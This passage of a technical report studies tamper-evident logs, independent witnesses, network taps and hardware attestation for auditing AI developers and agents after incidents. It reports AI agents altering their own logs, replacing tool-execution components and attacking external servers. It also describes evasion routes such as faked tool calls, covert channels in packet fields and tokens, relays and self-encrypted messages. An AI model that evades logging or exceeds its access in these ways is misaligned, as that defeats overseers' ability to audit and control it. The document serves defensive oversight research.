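Many current agents can write to their own log files, so they can change entries before anyone outside has the hashes. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked four popular open-source agents in their recommended configurations. By sending messages to the agents, they tampered with the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but failed to do so with Nanobot. NemoClaw runs the whole agent in a sandbox, but a sandbox can only protect a log stored outside it.

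Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the agent's runtime, the program that runs the model and its tools, be able to write to the log, and that the storage be append-only or tamper-evident. These measures are sensible for a personal assistant but not enough for a capable model in a hacking evaluation. Agents in the July incident had replaced part of the system that executes tool calls, so they could have controlled what a logger in that system recorded.

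It would be safer to log in two places. The server that runs the model can record every word the model produces, including each tool call it requests, and is normally outside the agent's container. A separate gateway between the container and the network can record what the container actually sends. Each should pass its entries to a third machine that accepts new entries but has no command for changing old ones. An agent that fakes a tool call inside its container would create a mismatch between the two logs. To hide the mismatch, the agent would have to break into at least one of the other machines.

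### Measured overhead

Tamper-evident logging adds very little delay. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports a median of about 48 microseconds per event for the full design, compared with 20 for plain logging in the same test. The new features added about 27 microseconds, which would make a tool call that takes a tenth of a second about 0.03% longer. Each entry took 512 bytes instead of 272. At 512 bytes each, entries for the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face would fit in about 9 MB, not counting content stored elsewhere.

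These results come from simulated tool calls on one computer. In a test on real agent traces, the design added about 14 microseconds, but that test covered only 38 events. In the simulated runs, about one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the program built a Merkle tree after every hundredth event and signed a transaction to publish the root on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. In real use, this work could run in the background.

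The structured entries also made the log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for safety-rule checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that one. The designers wrote both the incident and the queries, so the advantage is probably smaller in a real investigation.

Kao measured 28 microseconds per event on one processor thread, including the time to sign each entry, and about 280,000 events per second on 16 cores. This test also used synthetic data, and Kao's company has applied for patents on parts of the implementation. Signing every entry isn't necessary. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, signatures took 83% of the processing time, and they estimated that signing one root for every 16 entries would make the log about ten times faster. A signed root covers every record below it, so batching doesn't weaken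 an entry's protection once its root is signed. Signing in batches will matter more as developers move to post-quantum signatures, which are much larger.

None of these tests included storing every input and output of a frontier developer's models, which is likely to cost far more than the hashing.

### Rebuilt chains and false entries

Because these logs are fast to compute, they are also fast to forge. If nobody outside the company holds a hash, the company can change one entry and recompute the whole chain. At *Agent Flight Recorder*'s speed, rebuilding a log of 17,600 actions would take less than a second. The new chain would pass every internal check, including signature checks. Entries are safe only once an outsider receives a hash that covers them, so a company that sends a root once a day has up to a day to edit an entry. It could also maintain two logs and send different roots to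 different outsiders, which the next section covers.

An action that nobody logged leaves no gap in the chain, because the keeper assigns the sequence numbers. The chain also protects false entries as well as it protects true ones. Still, lying is risky for a company that has to commit within the hour, because it must choose its story before it knows what the victim's logs contain and can't adjust it when they appear. If OpenAI had wanted to hide its agents' role in July, it would have had to falsify the relevant entries by July 13, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and six days before OpenAI itself noticed the activity.

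## Independent witnesses against a log keeper who shows two versions

A Merkle root guarantees that people see the same log only if they hold the same root. A dishonest record keeper can create a "split view" by maintaining two logs, each valid on its own, and showing one to the regulator and the other to everyone else.

Suppose a developer's log holds four records, and record 3 describes an agent's connection to a victim's server. The victim has its own trace of the connection, so the developer shows the victim the true record. The regulator has no trace, so the developer shows it a false record 3 that describes a connection to an internal test machine. L3 is the hash of the true record, and L3* is the hash of the false one. The victim and the regulator already hold an honest checkpoint (a signed statement of a log's size and root) from when the log had two records.

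| | Victim | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Root at two records | N1-2 | N1-2 |
| Root at four records | H(N1-2, H(L3, L4)) | H(N1-2, H(L3*, L4)) |
| Proof that the log has only grown | H(L3, L4) | H(L3*, L4) |
| Proof that record 4 is in the log | L3 and N1-2 | L3* and N1-2 |

When a developer shows two viewers different versions of a log, every proof still passes, because each viewer recomputes the root that the developer signed for them. *Agent Flight Recorder* reports that in tests, hash chains and Merkle trees exposed none of ten forked logs, while comparison with roots published elsewhere exposed all ten.

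### Publishing and comparing checkpoints

The simplest remedy is to publish every checkpoint somewhere that shows everyone the same thing, such as a newspaper. A website is weaker because it can serve different pages to different visitors. Someone also has to keep the old checkpoints.

Viewers can also compare checkpoints with each other. If two checkpoints have the same log size but different roots, anyone with the developer's public key can confirm that the developer signed both. If the sizes differ, the viewers need a consistency proof from the developer, who can delay providing it. Comparison works only if viewers who saw different versions contact each other over a channel the developer doesn't control, which a regulator bound by confidentiality might never do.

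### Witnesses and thresholds

A witness is an independent party that signs a checkpoint only if it extends the last one the witness saw. The process has four steps:

1. The developer sends each witness the new checkpoint, with a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that witness signed.
2. The witness checks the proof, signs, and stores the new checkpoint in place of the old one.
3. The developer attaches the signatures to the checkpoint.
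4. A viewer accepts the checkpoint only if at least k of n named witnesses have signed it.

Witnesses never see the records, so they would also sign a log full of false entries.

The number of signatures required for each version, k, determines how many colluding witnesses the log can tolerate. Suppose f of the n witnesses collude with the developer and sign both versions. Each honest witness signs only one version, so the developer needs k − f honest witnesses for each, or 2(k − f) in total. Only n − f witnesses are honest, so a split view is impossible if 2(k − f) > n − f, which simplifies to f < 2k − n.

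| Signatures required | Colluding witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 7 |

*Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda, 2025) describes a working directory of encryption keys that requires signatures from two of three witnesses, which adds less than a second of delay. Viewers who check only the signatures in front of them could be deceived by the log and a single colluding witness, although Valsorda writes that this would take a quorum. His company, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of the witnesses. It could sign two versions itself, then send one to Google's witness and the other to the witness of Mullvad, a VPN company, so that each version had two signatures. A viewer could expose this by asking Google and Mullvad directly for the latest checkpoint each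 had signed.

### Timestamps and public ledgers

A timestamp service signs any hash it receives, so it would stamp the roots of both versions and wouldn't prevent a split view. It prevents only backdating, and only if it doesn't collude with the log keeper.

A blockchain puts all roots in one public order. If the developer posts two roots for the same period from one account, everyone can see both, and *Agent Flight Recorder* treats the later one as evidence of misbehavior. This assumes that the people running the blockchain don't collude to rewrite it. *Agent Flight Recorder* says that parties to a dispute need not agree on a neutral intermediary beforehand. They do have to agree on which account is the developer's, because otherwise the developer can give each viewer a different account. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December may also affect the elliptic-curve keys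 that the prototype uses to sign its transactions.

Cost is not much of an obstacle. Based on the prototype's figures, posting a root costs about $6.90 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about a quarter of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. Posting one every hour for a year would cost about $60,000 on Ethereum or $20 on the cheaper network, though fees fluctuate.

### What Certificate Transparency exposed

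Web certificates are the longest-running test of public logs. A certificate authority is an organization that vouches that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. If it vouches for the wrong key, an attacker can impersonate the site.

Under Certificate Transparency, an authority submits each certificate to at least two logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours, and browsers reject certificates that lack enough promises. Google's Chrome browser began requiring this for certificates from the authority Symantec in June 2016 and for all certificates issued after April 2018. Independent monitors read the logs and alert website owners to certificates they didn't request.

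The system has exposed misconduct. Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, cites the case against Symantec, in which several unauthorized certificates turned up in the logs. But this works only if someone checks the logs. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the certificate authority Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address the network company Cloudflare uses for a public service. Cloudflare learned of them from outside reports in September 2025, according to its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

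Certificate Transparency still depends on honest logs. For privacy and speed, none of the major browsers that Treitz examined checks that a certificate is actually in the log. A log could therefore sign a promise to include a certificate and never include it, and comparing checkpoints would not reveal the omission because the checkpoints would all agree. Treitz shows formally that auditing the promises can remove the need to trust the log, which comparing checkpoints cannot do. Chrome does some of this auditing by having users who opt in send promises to a Google monitor, which looks for the certificates in the logs. An investigator examining an AI developer should likewise insist on an inclusion proof against a witnessed checkpoint rather than accept a promise.

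### How certificate logs failed

Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log. In six cases, a log never added a certificate it had promised to add. In four, a log signed inconsistent checkpoints, which looks like a split view from outside. All four were mistakes. One operator reused a key for a test log, another mishandled a recovery from a database failure, and a third ruined two logs by connecting a test log to live data.

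Even a small hardware error can ruin a log. In 2021, a single bit flipped in a log called Yeti 2022, and a monitor noticed that the root hash it computed from 65,569,149 entries differed from the signed one. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) explains that the operator couldn't repair the log because that would have required finding a record to match the wrong hash. Websites were unaffected because browser rules allow for the failure of one log.

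AI developers will sometimes publish conflicting checkpoints by mistake, so a conflict proves that something went wrong but not that anyone lied. A developer could protect itself by sending its roots to two separate logs, so that one is still usable if the other fails. Regulators should also decide in advance how to treat a broken log, because otherwise a company could call any split view an accident.

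### What certificate logs cost

Running a log has become much cheaper. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, spent nearly a million dollars a year on its older logs, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). Each six-month section took 7 to 10 terabytes. A newer design serves the log as plain files instead of from a database, and Geomys runs one for about $10,000 a year, including hardware and bandwidth. *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log* (Valsorda) reports that the Geomys log held 314 GiB in June 2026. The largest six-month log so far has 1.93 billion entries, four times the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. A log that held only a 32-byte hash of each of those transcripts would take up about 15 GB.

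There are still few independent log operators. Most large certificate authorities other than Let's Encrypt mainly use logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo, according to *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, a 2026 post on the certificate-log mailing list. Google also makes the dominant browser and polices the logs, so a system meant to be distributed relies heavily on one company.

### Software signing and today's witness networks

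Sigstore is an open-source project that lets developers sign software and records the signatures in a public log called Rekor. Rekor receives about 20 million new entries a week, according to Sigstore's *Client statistics* (2025), a volume that an AI developer's log might also reach. In October 2025, Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log that would have witnessing built in, and the developers enabled witnessing the next month.

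Most users won't benefit soon, because Sigstore decided in 2026 to keep the old version as its default for the foreseeable future. Switching to the new version would break existing software, as will the move to post-quantum signatures, and the project would rather not disrupt users twice. Interviewees in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) hardly mentioned witnesses, so there is little sign that users were asking for them.

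The witness networks are also less mature than one would expect from the number of witnesses. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* counts 15 dedicated witness devices with custodians around the world, but one Google team is responsible for all of them, so a cautious investigator would count them as a single witness. Google warns that its development witnesses, one of which Valsorda's directory uses, are for testing only and that nobody should rely on them. Geomys also runs its witness as a test service, with no staff on call.

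IPng's *Certificate Transparency* reports that the network operator load-tested a witness with 50,000 logs at 600 requests a second. At that rate, one witness could serve 36,000 logs that each publish once a minute, so capacity is not the problem. IPng's test witnesses already have post-quantum keys, but its production witness was still under construction in mid-2026.

### Who could witness an AI developer's log

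Rival developers have the skills and a motive to expose each other. But they might be lenient with a competitor that also witnesses their own logs, and a government could pressure several of them at once. Cloud providers are good at keeping servers running, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in AI developers. A provider may also have run the computers under investigation, which would make it a record keeper too.

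Government safety institutes have fewer commercial conflicts of interest, but AISI's July incident shows that they may need to keep logs too, and they shouldn't witness their own. Universities and nonprofits could also serve as witnesses, since a witness needs little more than a reliable server and a well-protected key.

States that distrust one another make unusually good witnesses because they are unlikely to collude. In the dispute between countries A and B over an attack on A's power grid, the data center in B could have used seven witnesses and required five signatures. A would control two of the witnesses, B would control two, and the other three would be in neutral countries. B could order the data center and its own two witnesses to lie, but a third witness would also have to sign both versions of the log to create a split view. If A withheld its two signatures in protest, the log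 could continue with the other five. A would also have the checkpoints its witnesses signed before the attack, so it could check for itself that the log's earlier entries had not changed since.

Getting developers to take part may be harder than finding witnesses. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones, but AI has no equivalent of the browser to enforce logging. *Agent Flight Recorder* calls for a shared log standard for agents, modeled on Certificate Transparency, but a standard alone gives a company with something to hide no reason to join. Courts, insurers or large customers could create a reason by giving little weight to logs that nobody witnessed.

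### How often to publish

A checkpoint helps only if it goes out before the record keeper has a reason to lie. In the Hugging Face case, daily checkpoints would have been enough, because OpenAI noticed the activity six days after the attack ended. But a company whose monitors raise an alarm within seconds could rewrite the record before that day's checkpoint goes out, so companies with faster monitoring need more frequent checkpoints.

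Publishing a checkpoint once a minute seems a reasonable target. The attack on Hugging Face averaged two or three actions a minute, so at any moment the log keeper could have revised the records of very few actions, compared with about 4,000 under a daily schedule. Valsorda's directory can already issue a checkpoint every second.

Checkpoints have to be due on a fixed schedule, even when the log hasn't grown. Otherwise a company could wait while it decided what to record, and outsiders couldn't tell the delay from a quiet period. Someone also has to watch for missing checkpoints, since a witness that only signs what it receives won't raise an alarm. The target for certificate logs, 99% uptime over three months, would be far too lenient here because it allows almost 22 hours of downtime.

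### What checkpoints reveal about business volume

Frequent checkpoints can give away trade secrets. If the log has 1,000,000,000 records at 12:00 and 1,000,600,000 at 12:01, anyone who sees both checkpoints knows the developer added 600,000 records in that minute. Over a few months, a rival acting as witness could chart the developer's growth, its outages and the response to each new model. Publishing a checkpoint whenever a batch filled up would also leak information, through the irregular timing.

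The developer can avoid this by building a separate Merkle tree for each minute's records and adding only that tree's root to the witnessed log. The witnessed log then grows by one entry a minute, however many records the company produces. To prove a record is included, the developer shows that it belongs to the minute's tree and that the tree's root is in the witnessed log. The length of the proof for the minute's tree still reveals roughly how many records the minute held, but only to the investigator who receives it. Padding every tree to the same size with random values would hide the number from the investigator too.

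## Detecting activity that was never logged

Completeness is harder to check than integrity, because a hash cannot reveal that a record was never made. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and the logger records only 999, an investigator needs evidence from outside the log to detect the omission.

### Making omissions leave a trace

Most logs record an action after it happens, so an agent that disables the logger first can act unseen. Logging beforehand closes this gap. The gateway between the agent and the network writes an entry such as "agent 12 asks to connect to this address", waits for a signed receipt from the log, and only then opens the connection. If the logger stops, the agent can't open new connections. Waiting for witnesses to sign as well could take up to a second, which is probably worthwhile only for risky actions. This method fails if the agent finds a way around the gateway.

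Each request should end in exactly one recorded outcome: a result, a refusal, an error or a timeout. A request with no outcome needs an explanation, and an outcome with no request means that something ran without being logged. This rule would have exposed the replies that SWE-agent discarded, because the requests that produced them would have had no recorded outcome.

A dishonest record keeper could conceal a request by recording that it ended in a hardware failure, so investigators need to know how many failures are normal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, using figures that Meta published about training its Llama 3 models. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 failures a day. Investigators would have reason to question a company that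 reported 1,000, but they would not notice a handful of false ones.

Sequence numbers reveal a missing entry only if the record keeper can't renumber the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the AI chips themselves to count jobs. Each chip would sign a certificate for every job it ran and keep the total in a counter that can only increase, for instance by burning tiny fuses. An investigator would send the chip a random number, and the chip would sign its total together with that number, so the record keeper couldn't reuse an old answer. If the chip reports 5,210 certificates and the record keeper produces 5,208, two are missing. A second counter could advance whenever the chip ran without approved firmware. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips' security features are robust enough for this.

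### Matching the log against other people's records

Customers have their own copies of their requests to a model and its responses. An investigator can pick 300 of a customer's requests at random and ask for an inclusion proof for each. If all 300 are in the log, the investigator can be 95% confident that the log is missing less than 1% of that customer's requests. But customers know nothing about a developer's internal runs, where the 2026 incidents began.

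A cloud provider's records cover internal runs too, because the developer has to rent machines for them. The provider knows which machines ran, for how long, and how much data they sent. These records are no help when the developer owns the data center, and they are weaker evidence when the provider has invested in the developer.

Network operators can record which addresses exchanged data, when, and how much, but usually not the content. They may not keep these records for long. Even a demanding US government rule, which federal agencies had to follow until May 2026, required them to keep full copies of their network traffic for only 72 hours. Copies deleted on that schedule would have been gone before OpenAI noticed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

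### Comparing logged work with chip-hours

Unlogged work still takes up chips. If the investigator knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran, the logged work should account for nearly all of that time. Baker and colleagues give this formula for one version of the check:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose a site runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, and the developer declares 10^25 operations. At 40% utilization, the declared work would take 6.9 million chip-hours, and the remaining 4% could be idle time. At 50%, it would take only 5.6 million, leaving nearly a quarter of the chip-hours unaccounted for.

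The result depends heavily on utilization, which the investigator has to guess and which ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the hardware. If investigators assume a high value, they will accuse honest companies that use their chips inefficiently. If they assume a low one, a cheat can hide work in the gap between assumed and actual utilization. A cheat can also declare the same job twice, or submit code containing pointless calculations that it never ran. Power meters offer another estimate, but the energy a chip uses per operation varies with the type of calculation, memory use and cooling.

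Traffic between servers can help distinguish training from ordinary use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this on two servers with two chips each. Training sent about 1 GB a second between the servers, while answering requests averaged about 10 KB. A training method designed to communicate rarely cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Their traffic counters ran as software on the monitored machines, so a record keeper could tamper with them unless something else protected that software.

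These checks might catch an unlogged training run, but they would almost certainly miss an attack. Roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. If each had written 50 tokens a second without a pause, together they would have needed 18 chips at the speed Cankaya and colleagues assume, 2,000 tokens per second per chip. A larger model would need more chips, but even 200 would be 0.1% of a 200,000-chip site, far less than the uncertainty in the utilization estimate.

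### Network taps at the edge of the data center

The strongest proposal, from Cankaya and colleagues, would put a "Secure Gateway Device" on every cable between a data center and the outside world, so that the record keeper doesn't control the logging. The device hashes the contents of everything that passes in either direction and sends only the hashes to the investigator. The record keeper stores the matching plaintext. If it leaves an action out of its own log, the investigator still has a hash of the traffic and can demand the plaintext.

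The design is meant for treaties between rival states, where neither side trusts chips made by the other. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, follows a customer's request through such a system:

1. The request enters over a tapped cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way, mixed with file transfers, maintenance sessions and other customers' traffic.
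2. The tap hashes the packets in groups, without interpreting what they contain.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fiber. A splitter, which is just fused glass with no electronics, gives both parties a copy of the signal. Each party notes when the hashes arrive. The tap sends no timestamps of its own, because their last digits could hide a message.
4. The record keeper computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap is not leaking secrets.
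5. The record keeper stores the plaintext and writes a manifest, a list of claims about which hashes belong to which files.

The groups of packets that are hashed together do not line up with the answers. For example, suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and two answers have 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash starts with the remaining 40. To reproduce the first hash, the record keeper needs both answers and the exact order of the packets.

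Each hash also has to cover enough tokens to prevent guessing. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so an investigator could hash every possible one-token packet and find the one that matches. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

Even with hashing, a record keeper could smuggle information out in packet fields that the sender fills in freely, such as the port number. Choosing between port 5000 and port 5001 conveys one bit, which at 1,000 connections a second adds up to about 10 MB a day. The gateway therefore overwrites such fields with random values. If either party chose these values, it could use them to send messages, so each party commits to a random number before both reveal theirs, and the gateway combines the two. The gateway also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so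 that their timing carries little information.

All of this assumes that the data center has no other way to communicate. Someone has to guard the building, inspect the cabling and check for radio signals, and neither the gateway's design nor its cost estimate includes this work.

### How a challenge runs

The investigator can challenge any stored hash, months later if necessary. In Cankaya's system, the check takes place in a sealed room inside the data center, so the plaintext never leaves the site:

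1. The investigator sends the chosen hashes into the room over a one-way link.
2. The record keeper supplies the matching plaintext, the manifest entries and the technical details needed to repeat the computation.
3. At least three separate computers, one trusted by each party and one by a third party, hash the plaintext and compare the results with the challenged hashes.
4. They re-run the computation, which the section "Checking a recorded output by recomputing or proving it" explains, and check whether the content breaks any agreed rule.
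5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room, and both parties see it.

If the plaintext is missing or doesn't match its hash, the record keeper has failed the challenge. The investigator then knows that the record keeper can't or won't show something that crossed the boundary, but not what it was. If the plaintext matches but re-running it gives a different output, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate. If the computers disagree, the parties also investigate, and no verdict is released from the room.

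Missing plaintext could also result from a broken disk. Cankaya warns that cheats will exploit any tolerance for malfunctions, but that treating every bug as a violation would soon destroy an agreement. The parties therefore need to test the system for typical faults and agree in advance on the steps of an investigation. For lost data, it seems fair to put the burden on the record keeper, because otherwise losing the data would be the best response to an awkward challenge. The record keeper can inexpensively reduce the risk of accidental loss by keeping a second copy.

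Customers lose some privacy even though the investigator never reads the plaintext, because the record keeper has to store their data for as long as challenges are possible. This includes data it would normally delete or never store.

Random challenges work well against widespread cheating. If a share p of the records is false, an investigator who makes n challenges finds at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 3,000 challenges, the investigator has a 95% chance of catching a record keeper that falsifies one record in a thousand, however large the site is.

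Random challenges are nearly useless for finding a single attack. If the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face had each fallen under a different hash, out of a billion from that month, 3,000 random challenges would have had about a 5% chance of hitting at least one of those hashes. An investigator with a victim's log can do much better by challenging every hash from the few seconds around each recorded action.

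### Bandwidth, cost and prototypes

Traffic at the edge of an AI data center is light, because text is small compared with the calculations behind it. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates less than 1 gigabit a second for a unit of 256 chips and about 600 gigabits a second for a site with 200,000. These estimates cover only the traffic from serving a language model, and real sites also carry other data.

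To allow for that, Cankaya multiplies the traffic by 100. Handling that much traffic would take about 150 reprogrammable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which uses the hardware in this example, cost about $9.3 billion, so the taps would add just under 0.01% to its cost. Taps inside a data center would cost more, roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the data center's cost.

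The estimate covers only the cost of parts, and storage would cost much more than the taps. For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of plaintext would take up to 1,260 petabytes, which would require about €22.5 million of hard disks. They assume the site sends each token separately in a 200-byte wrapper, so better packaging and compression could greatly reduce the amount of data.

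Cankaya and colleagues have tested the gateway only as a software simulation, which ran at about 39 megabits a second, some 8,000 times slower than the outgoing traffic they expect from a 100,000-chip site. Most of the components already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers have built a switch that scrubs packets at 100 gigabits a second. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Ulyssean and Amodo have also prototyped physical taps for AI verification, in 2025 and 2026 respectively. The remaining work is to combine these parts into a system that two hostile parties would accept, and to have experts try to break it.

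### Deciding whether only the declared code ran

A tap at the edge of a cluster records the data going in and out, but not what happens inside. A record keeper could therefore run an undeclared job and send out only a short result. To catch this, Baker and colleagues consider taps between servers or even between individual chips, which would record samples of the data and of the small programs that the chips execute. The investigator would then have to determine from these samples whether the cluster ran the declared code and nothing else. They call this "an unsolved problem."

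Investigators could work out what traffic the declared code should produce and compare it with the sampled traffic, or try to reconstruct the code from the samples. Both are difficult because the traffic is mostly long lists of numbers, and a cheat could disguise one model's weights as another job's data. There is also far too much traffic to store, since a single tap would fill a 1 TB disk in 0.1 to 10 seconds.

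Edge taps avoid part of the problem by checking only whether the outputs follow from the inputs and the declared model. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough outputs pass this check, the cluster would not have had time for hidden work as well. But this argument needs a good estimate of how much work the chips could have done, which brings back the difficulties of chip accounting. Cankaya's overview has little on this so far and leaves the rest to research that others have not yet published.

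An investigator can also fill a machine's memory with random data, leaving no room for a hidden job, and then request pieces of that data at unpredictable moments. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it can't have been holding another model in that memory. Filling the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes and interrupts their normal work, so this method suits occasional inspections better than continuous monitoring.

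### When a developer denies an attack

In the dispute between countries A and B, suppose the data center in B belongs to a developer that denies any part in the attack on A's power grid. Taps have been running at the data center for a year, and A holds the hashes. The grid's operator logged 5,000 hostile connections over three days, with the time and content of each.

A challenges every hash from the seconds around each connection. The developer opens them all in the sealed room, where the computers search for the grid's addresses and the commands its operator recorded. This requires a small change to the design. The gateway hashes the contents of packets but not their headers, so it would also have to hash the destination address, which is in the header.

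The developer's own log should have an entry for each outgoing connection that the tap recorded. If the log and the tap's records agree and neither contains the attack, two separate systems support the denial. A network operator in a third country could add evidence from its own records. If those records show no traffic between the data center and the grid, A's evidence may be wrong or forged.

A relay would defeat the simplest version of this search. The developer's agents could send instructions to a rented server in another country, and that server could attack the grid an hour later. The tap would record a connection to an unremarkable address at a time that doesn't match the attack. A would need the relay's own records, or would have to challenge all of the site's traffic from the preceding days and search it for the instructions.

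The instructions may also be encrypted, in which case the tap hashes the encrypted data and the developer can satisfy the challenge without revealing the data's contents. A developer that controls the server can store the keys and hand them over in the sealed room. But some hardware prevents even the machine's owner from reading the keys, and an agent can encrypt a message itself and throw away the key. A should therefore require the developer to be able to explain all outgoing traffic, and should count any unreadable traffic as unexplained.

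The attack may have come from a cluster that the developer never listed, which the taps at this data center would not cover. To find hidden clusters, Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, along with whistleblower programs and ordinary intelligence work. These measures are meant to find projects that use thousands of chips for months, but a few dozen chips could be enough for an attack, and the developer could rent those under another name.

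A model may also cause an incident without running on its developer's machines, because its weights can be copied. A thief could run a stolen copy anywhere, and anyone could do the same if the developer has published the weights. Taps make theft harder but don't rule it out. Someone who controlled every output of a 200,000-chip site could hide about 0.1 bits in each token that re-running would not reveal. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this would be enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days.

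Because of these gaps, a clean result should reassure A only partly. Suppose A initially puts the probability of guilt at 50% and believes a guilty developer would have had a 20% chance of passing by one of these routes. If an innocent developer would always pass, a clean result lowers the probability of guilt to about 17%. The developer can make a much stronger case that no machine at the listed site sent this traffic to the grid during those three days than that its models were not involved.

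## Hardware attestation of the code that ran

Hardware attestation is meant to show which program or model produced the traffic that network taps record, since the taps can't show this themselves. A chip inside the machine signs a report with a key that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to access.

Chips that do this contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine (a software-defined computer) and encrypt its memory so the host's operating system can't read it. Intel's older SGX does the same for single programs. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protection to GPUs, the chips that run most AI models.

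### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose an investigator wants to check that a developer's server is running an approved program, one that serves a model and logs every output.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a secret in the chip. The chip's signing key comes from this secret, and the manufacturer issues a certificate tying the key to a genuine chip with a particular identity number.
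2. When the server starts, each piece of software is hashed by the one before it, starting from code built into the chip. The chip adds each hash to a hash chain and keeps the newest value in a register. Software can extend the chain but can't reset it without a restart, so a malicious component can't remove its own hash.
3. The investigator sends the server a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs a report containing the register's value, its identity number, its firmware version and the random number.
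5. The investigator checks the signature, the certificate and the random number, which rules out an old report.
6. The investigator compares the hashes with published reference values.

The last step takes the most work. The manufacturer publishes reference values for its firmware, and *GPU Claims* describes how Nvidia's verifier also checks whether the certificates behind those values have expired or been revoked. The serving program is harder to check. If the developer supplies a hash without the source code, a match proves only that the server runs whatever the developer chose. To compute the hash themselves, outsiders need the source code and a build process that always produces the same bytes.

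A mismatch doesn't prove tampering. Nvidia warned customers that some of its Hopper GPUs could fail attestation after a legitimate repair. The repair permanently switched off faulty memory channels, which changed the chip's measurements, and older drivers didn't recognize the change.

Hashes taken at start-up don't cover files the program opens later, such as the model's weights, so the program has to hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the register. *PAL*M* (2026), a research design for attesting properties of large generative models, combines Intel's TDX with an Nvidia H100 GPU. Attested weights would have helped the METR and Redwood team, which had only OpenAI's labels to show which model had produced each transcript. The team could have compared the hash in each attestation report with the hash of OpenAI's stored model, once OpenAI had decrypted it under supervision.

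### Combining reports from CPUs and GPUs

An AI server typically has one or two CPUs and eight GPUs, and a report from one chip doesn't cover the others. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that Nvidia's confidential mode needs a protected virtual machine on the CPU. Software in that virtual machine requests a report from each GPU, checks it and sets up an encrypted connection. Since the CPU's report covers this software, an investigator who has reviewed the code can rely on its checks. A verification service can also combine the reports. Intel's service checks the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and returns both results together.

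The investigator must check that the reports come from the same server. Otherwise the owner could pair its own CPU with a genuine report from a GPU somewhere else. Each report must also be securely linked to the network connection, because a dishonest server might otherwise relay an honest server's report and receive data meant for the honest server. In July 2026, Sardar (2026) presented a flaw in one way of making this link and argued against adopting it as a standard.

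A site with 200,000 GPUs has about 25,000 servers, so one round of attestation would produce roughly 225,000 reports. The developer could put them in a Merkle tree, publish the root and open a random sample on request. Each server could also check the reports of the servers it works with before sharing data with them. The investigator still needs an independent list of the chips on site, because a server that never reports leaves no gap in the tree.

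### Giving the log's signing key only to approved code

Attestation can keep a log's signing key away from the company's managers:

1. The approved logging program starts inside a TEE and generates a key pair there. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
2. The program obtains an attestation report that includes a hash of the new public key.
3. Witnesses check the report against the program's reference value and register the public key.
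4. From then on, they accept only checkpoints signed with that key.

If the company modifies the program, the program's hash changes, and the witnesses reject the new version's key until someone has reviewed the code. A program that needs the same key after a restart can get it from a key server that releases the key only to software with the approved hash.

Sachde proposes using such keys to ensure that operators of Certificate Transparency logs add the certificates they have promised to add. Microsoft already runs a ledger this way. IOActive's *Microsoft Signing Transparency Service Security Assessment* (2025) describes it as an append-only ledger that runs inside a TEE and issues a receipt for each entry.

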